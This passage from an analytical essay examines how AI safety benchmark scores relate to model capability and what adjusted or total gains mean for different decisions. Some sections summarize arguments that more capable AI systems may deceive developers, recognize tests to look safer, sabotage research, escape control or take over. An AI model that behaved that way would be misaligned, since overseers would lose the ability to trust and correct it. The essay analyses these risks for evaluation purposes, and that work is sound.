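| B | 90% | Always 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 60% | 90% on half its answers, 30% on the rest, correctly in both cases | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model B has the best Brier score despite having the worst calibration, because its answers are more accurate. The Brier score also mostly tracks accuracy across real chat models, while calibration error does not. Ren and colleagues therefore consider the Brier score suitable for comparing calibration methods on one model, but misleading for comparing different models.

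If greater capability made models better judges of their own reliability, the improvement would show up as lower calibration error. Regressing the Brier score on capability would subtract that improvement along with the gain in accuracy.

However, the refinement term depends on more than accuracy. Models A and C are equally accurate and both have zero calibration error, but users can tell from C's confidence which answers are likely to be wrong. Dropping the refinement term also hides this useful difference.

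### Measuring the false gains one at a time

Suppose the 14-point gain had turned out to contain the following parts:

| Source of the change in score | Points | Change in behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect of the training | 4 | Yes |
| Better understanding of people, through capability | 8 | Yes |
| More frequent recognition of tests, through capability | 3 | No |
| More facts on questions meant to test honesty, through capability | 2 | No |
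| Fewer harmless failures, through capability | −3 | No |

The true gain is 12 points. Regressing the score on training and capability gives an estimate of 4, because it removes eight real points along with the two false ones. The regression uses only how the score varies with capability, which doesn't distinguish real points from false ones. Without adjustment, the estimate is 14, which happens to be closer.

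Measuring each source would give the right answer. The analyst could test the models in conversations that resemble ordinary use, replace the factual questions, and stop counting failed attempts as safe. These changes are best made together in one new test, because their effects can overlap. For instance, recognizing a phone-based test gains an agent nothing if it cannot operate a phone.

A capability control can also fail to remove a false safety gain. In the models that Nayan and colleagues studied, instruction training improved recognition of tests more than size did. A safety method might likewise teach a model to recognize tests without raising its capability score. Regression on capability would then count the resulting rise in the safety score as the method's direct effect, and only a test that the model did not recognize would show that the gain was false.

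## Whether to report the total gain or the gain beyond capability

Suppose an analyst has removed every false gain from a developer's safety score, leaving a real gain of 14 points. Ten of those points came through improved capability, so the developer could report a gain of either 14 or 4. Ren and colleagues never subtract capability from a safety score, but their arguments for differential safety progress are the best case for caring about the 4-point gain. Some of those arguments concern who deserves money or credit, while others concern how dangerous a model is, and they do not all support reporting the same number.

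### Why gains from capability might not count

AI companies will make their models more capable whether or not anyone works on safety. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested, which had no chat training, capability scores had a rank correlation of 96.5% with the computing power used to train them. The supply of computing power keeps growing, so a safety problem that shrinks as models improve will probably shrink without help from safety researchers, who could instead work on problems that will persist.

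adamk and colleagues add that this choice may become urgent. If AI systems take over much of AI research, capability could advance very quickly while safety researchers have only a small budget of computing power. They could not afford to spend it on making models smarter.

Ren and colleagues also describe how capability work comes to be treated as safety work. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators pick benchmarks that make them look responsible. Researchers label ordinary projects as safety research to win grants, and people assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety. A company that can earn a reputation for safety by training a larger model has less reason to pay for other safety work.

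Researchers could prevent much of this by agreeing to compare safety methods only on the same model. But Ren and colleagues expect such norms to weaken once a benchmark becomes popular, because the easiest way to rank first is to start with a better model.

Their last argument is that capability brings its own dangers, because the same growth in capability that makes a model more truthful also makes it more useful to someone planning an attack. They tested models on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and scored it so that knowing less counts as safer. The correlations between these scores and capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity.

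### What research money adds

A funder wants to know how much safer models will be with its money than without it. This total effect can differ greatly from the direct effect, because a funded project may give developers capability they would not otherwise have had.

Take the method that adds 4 points directly and raises capability by 2 units, each worth 5 points. Suppose developers already plan to buy enough extra computing power to raise capability from 0 to 2 next year. Without the method, their models would then score 70. What the method adds depends on whether they still buy the computing power:

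| What developers do once they have the method | Capability | Safety score | Gain over 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the purchase | 2 | 74 | 4 |
| Buy half as much | 3 | 79 | 9 |
| Buy all of it | 4 | 84 | 14 |

If *q* is the share of the method's capability gain that merely replaces a gain developers would have made anyway, then

points added = *d* + *gk*(1 − *q*) = 4 + 10(1 − *q*)

A regression that controls for capability gives 4 points, which is the right answer for the funder only if *q* is 1. Suppose a rival project would cost the same, add 6 points and not change capability. If extra capability does no harm, the funder should prefer the rival when *q* is above 0.8 and the original method when *q* is lower.

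The argument from scale amounts to the claim that *q* is close to 1. That is plausible when the gain comes from understanding users better, since companies profit from that and will pursue it themselves. It is less plausible for an expensive technique that no company was planning to develop. If the method produces the ten-point gain in January and more computing power would have produced it in December, the gain is still a real addition for eleven months.

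Safety research can also add a good deal that scale does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. A funder could support such work without settling the value of *q*, because the work's benefit does not depend on extra capability.

### Methods that make safety rise faster with capability

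adamk and colleagues write that the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Developers would then get safer models automatically as they built more capable ones. A capability control can hide exactly this kind of success.

Suppose safety currently follows 60 + 5*C*, and a new technique changes this to 60 + 8*C* without affecting capability itself:

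| Capability | Safety without the technique | Safety with it | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 76 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 92 | 12 |

A developer that tests the technique only on a model with a capability of 0 will find no benefit. If every developer adopts it anyway, an analyst who fits a new line to the latest models gets a slope of 8. A model with a capability of 2 then scores 76, as the line predicts, so its residualized score is zero. Before the technique existed, a model with that capability scored 70, and its residualized score was also zero. The residualized scores therefore don't show the real improvement of six points. An analyst who keeps the old line, fitted to models without the technique, would still see it.

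The benchmark's capabilities correlation would probably rise too, so the benchmark would look more open to safetywashing because researchers had succeeded. Ren and colleagues allow for this. They recommend judging a technique partly by how strongly it ties safety to scale, and moving on to other problems once developers have widely adopted it. That is sensible advice about what to study next. It also means that a high correlation can result from earlier safety research and does not prove that safety researchers contributed nothing.

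To show that a technique steepens the slope of safety against capability, researchers need to test it at several levels of capability. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes training meant to make safety and capability rise together. The training substantially improved the safety of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, while the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions slipped a little. This is good evidence that the training reduces capability only slightly. Testing whether it makes safety grow faster with scale would require training small and large models in the same way and comparing the gains.

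### Who gets the credit

Two hypothetical companies each raise their chatbot's safety score from 60 to 74 and its capability by two units. At the first company, a new safety method caused both gains. At the second, the safety method added 4 points of safety without changing capability, and a larger pretraining run added the other 10. A regression of safety on training and capability gives an effect of 4 points for both methods, even though the first company's safety team is responsible for all 14 points of its gain.

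Each company could find the right figure by training the same base model with and without its safety method and comparing the results. At the second company, both versions would come from the larger pretraining run, so the ten points from scale would cancel out. The comparison therefore avoids giving the safety method false credit without controlling for anything the method changed.

Taken literally, Ren and colleagues' rule against claiming improved safety without differential progress would stop a company from saying that its larger model harms fewer people, even if that were true and useful to customers. A narrower rule would be enough, under which the company may report the improvement as long as it says how much came with scale and doesn't credit that part to its safety team.

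A commenter on the article by adamk and colleagues pointed out that how much a company can gain from a misleading claim depends on how far the score climbs as capability grows, as well as on the correlation. If two units of capability raise a score by only 0.4 points, a company has almost nothing to advertise even when the correlation is near-perfect, and a safety method that adds 4 points will stand out. If the same two units raise the score by 10 points, readers could easily miss the method's contribution. One of the study's co-authors broadly agreed and thought the paper could have made this explicit.

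The worry about eroding norms applies to residualized scores as well as raw ones. A company that ignores an agreement to compare like with like could also choose reference models that make its gain look larger. In the 14-point example, reference models that give a line with a slope of 5 leave a gain of 4, while ones that give a slope of 3 leave a gain of 8. Benchmarks designed to be unrelated to capability are harder to manipulate this way.

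A collection made up only of such benchmarks, though, would leave out every way in which capability makes models safer, so it could guide research but would give an incomplete picture of how safe models are. Similarly, adamk and colleagues analyze benchmarks that researchers try to improve on and exclude "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached some threshold. A low correlation with capability also may not last. TruthfulQA appeared to track scale less closely among weaker models than it does now, and adamk and colleagues think the same change may happen with sycophancy.

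### Capability as a source of risk

Misuse is only one of the dangers that grow with capability. Another is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from an AI safety group, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons to expect this risk to grow:

- **More chance of serious misalignment.** An AI that can do more reasoning out of its developers' sight is more likely to end up deceiving them and working against them without anyone noticing.
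- **More use and more freedom.** Companies give capable systems harder work, wider access and less supervision, because this is productive.
- **More chance of success.** A capable system is better at sabotaging research, escaping its developers' control and holding on to power afterwards.

Greenblatt roughly guesses how much risk AI systems would pose if their developers made no special effort against hidden misalignment. Systems that triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold, and to 25% for systems just able to automate it fully. If these guesses are right, developers would have to cut the risk by 95% at the second stage and by 99% at the third to keep it at the level of the first.

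Only the first of the three reasons concerns how a model behaves in a given situation. The others concern the situations people put it in and how much damage it can do there, which safety benchmarks rarely cover. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the overall risk as higher than for earlier models, though still very low. The model was much more capable, and people gave it more autonomy.

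Anthropic reasons that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Suppose a new model makes half as many harmful attempts per task, but each is three times as likely to succeed and the company uses the model for twice as many sensitive tasks. Harm is then 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 times as frequent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's mountaineering analogy, in which a careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because clients will follow the experienced guide up much harder mountains.

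Some evidence suggests that behaviour itself can get worse as capability increases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs in several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Where this happens, an ordinary total effect on the safety score already includes the decline in behaviour.

### A safety score is not a measure of risk

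Engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Few safety benchmarks measure both. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on simple proportions, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity. They remark that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2, despite being far better at most things, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

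The expected number of failures also depends on how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful or toxic test requests, about twice its 2.2% rate for test requests about self-harm. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the expected number of failures is about six times as high for them as for self-harm requests.

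Ren and colleagues are right that a model can improve on a safety benchmark while the overall risk rises. Suppose capability raises a model's safety score from 80 to 90, which halves its failures, but each failure now does three times as much damage. Expected harm rises by half, from 20 × 1 = 20 to 10 × 3 = 30.

Controlling for capability does not reveal this 50% rise in harm. If the model's capability predicts a score of 90, the residualized gain is zero, which reflects the rise no better than the raw gain of 10 points does. The control subtracts capability's benefit to the score without counting the damage, so anyone worried about misuse has to measure the damage separately. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing people and AI together to see which malicious tasks they can accomplish. If 2% of volunteers complete a dangerous task alone and 10% complete it with a chatbot's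 help, the chatbot has raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, whatever its refusal rate.

A capability control is still useful here. A developer that tries to remove weapons knowledge from a model might use one to check whether the model knows less than others of equal capability. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release needs to know how much dangerous knowledge is left.

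### Matching the number to the question

A release decision concerns a whole product, and several products can use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of one model that the company released in September. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and is for vetted users. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone, and on most interfaces it hands suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable performs nearly the same as the older model on cybersecurity tasks. The two versions have the same underlying capability, so adjusting for it could not show which one is safe to offer to the public.

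Uncertainty can also change the decision even if the measured behaviour stays the same. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Knowing whether the gain was 14 points or 4 would do little to help Anthropic judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

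Five common questions call for different estimands and different comparisons:

| Question | Estimand | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this model safe to deploy? | Expected harm from the whole product in use, including its safeguards | Releasing it or not releasing it, judged against a limit set beforehand |
| Did this method help? | Total effect of the method on safe behaviour | The same base models with and without the method |
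| Where should research money go? | Safety added beyond what would have happened anyway | The likely future with the funding and without it |
| Which developer does better at a given capability? | Difference in average safety at that capability | Models from each developer with the same capability score |
| Will scale solve this? | Change in safe behaviour as capability grows | Small and large models built in the same way |

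Only the question about developers requires holding capability fixed, and even there the result just describes existing models.

We can use a trend across past models to answer the question about scale only if developers keep increasing safety training as they have so far. adamk and colleagues accept that correlations make the most sense among models built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. The models also have to cover a range of capability similar to the one developers expect to reach, because a problem that shrinks among weak models can return among strong ones.

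### A dashboard that penalizes capability openly

Someone who thinks capability is dangerous can build a penalty for it into a safety rating. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, which lets users add such a penalty. The index rates 18 models on the four kinds of risk in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is a research project, not an official EU tool, and Emmerson and colleagues say it does not certify compliance with the law.

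The rating combines a safety score *s* with a capability measure *c* from a public index, both out of 100:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user sets *w* with a slider. At *w* = 0 the rating is just the safety score. At *w* = 1 it ignores safety and depends only on how weak the model is. Two invented models show how much the setting matters:

| Model | *s* | *c* | Rating at *w* = 0 | Rating at *w* = 0.5 | Rating at *w* = 1 |
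| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | 80 | 70 | 80 | 49 | 30 |
| Weaker | 70 | 50 | 70 | 59 | 50 |

The stronger model behaves more safely, but the weaker one gets the better rating once *w* passes about 0.21.

This penalty differs from a capability control. Suppose the weaker model's capability rises from 50 to 60 and its safety score from 70 to 80, exactly as the trend among other models predicts. Its residualized score does not change, but at *w* = 0.5 its dashboard rating falls from 59 to 57. A residualized score excludes safety gains that come with capability, whereas the dashboard counts them and then penalizes the capability.

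The penalty for capability also grows as models improve. At *w* = 0.5, the weaker model needs about 1.4 more points of safety to offset one more point of capability, and the stronger one needs about 2.7. Nobody has shown that harm grows at this rate. A general capability index is also a crude proxy for the ability to do damage, since a model can get better at poetry or accounting without becoming more dangerous.

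Still, the slider makes the value judgement visible. A user can see that the ranking reverses at 0.21 and decide whether capability deserves that much weight. A residualized score hides a similar judgement in the slope of a fitted line. Even with the slider, though, users may not fully understand the score. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard and answered a questionnaire, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

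### What to report

A developer can serve readers with different questions by publishing five things about a safety gain. For the 14-point method, a report could look like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 60 without the method, 74 with it |
| Total gain | 14 points, with the method assigned at random |
| Adjusted gain | 4 points, from a regression on training and capability |
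| Assumed causal diagram | The method affects safety directly and through capability; capability and safety have no hidden common cause |
| When capability was measured | After the method |

The last two items determine what the adjusted gain means. Here the adjusted gain of 4 points is an estimate of the direct effect, but controlling for the base models' capability instead would have left the gain at about 14. A reader who sees only "4 points after adjustment for capability" cannot tell which analysis the developer ran. The developer should also report a range of uncertainty for both gains and list the models used to estimate the adjusted one.

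Many evaluations do not collect enough information for this. Of the 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour in the *Taxonomy* review, 24 measured only safety, so their results cannot show whether a method changed capability.

*ReSI* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist attacks and recover from them, comes closer. It reports results for four base models before and after training, including scores on general tests. All four got slightly worse at following precise instructions, by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, three of them changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points. Little of any safety gain in these three is likely to have come through general capability, so the total and direct effects should be close. The fourth, Ministral, lost more knowledge and reasoning ability. If that loss made it behave less safely, the direct effect of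 the training was larger than the total gain, and a developer deciding whether to use the method on Ministral should use the total gain.
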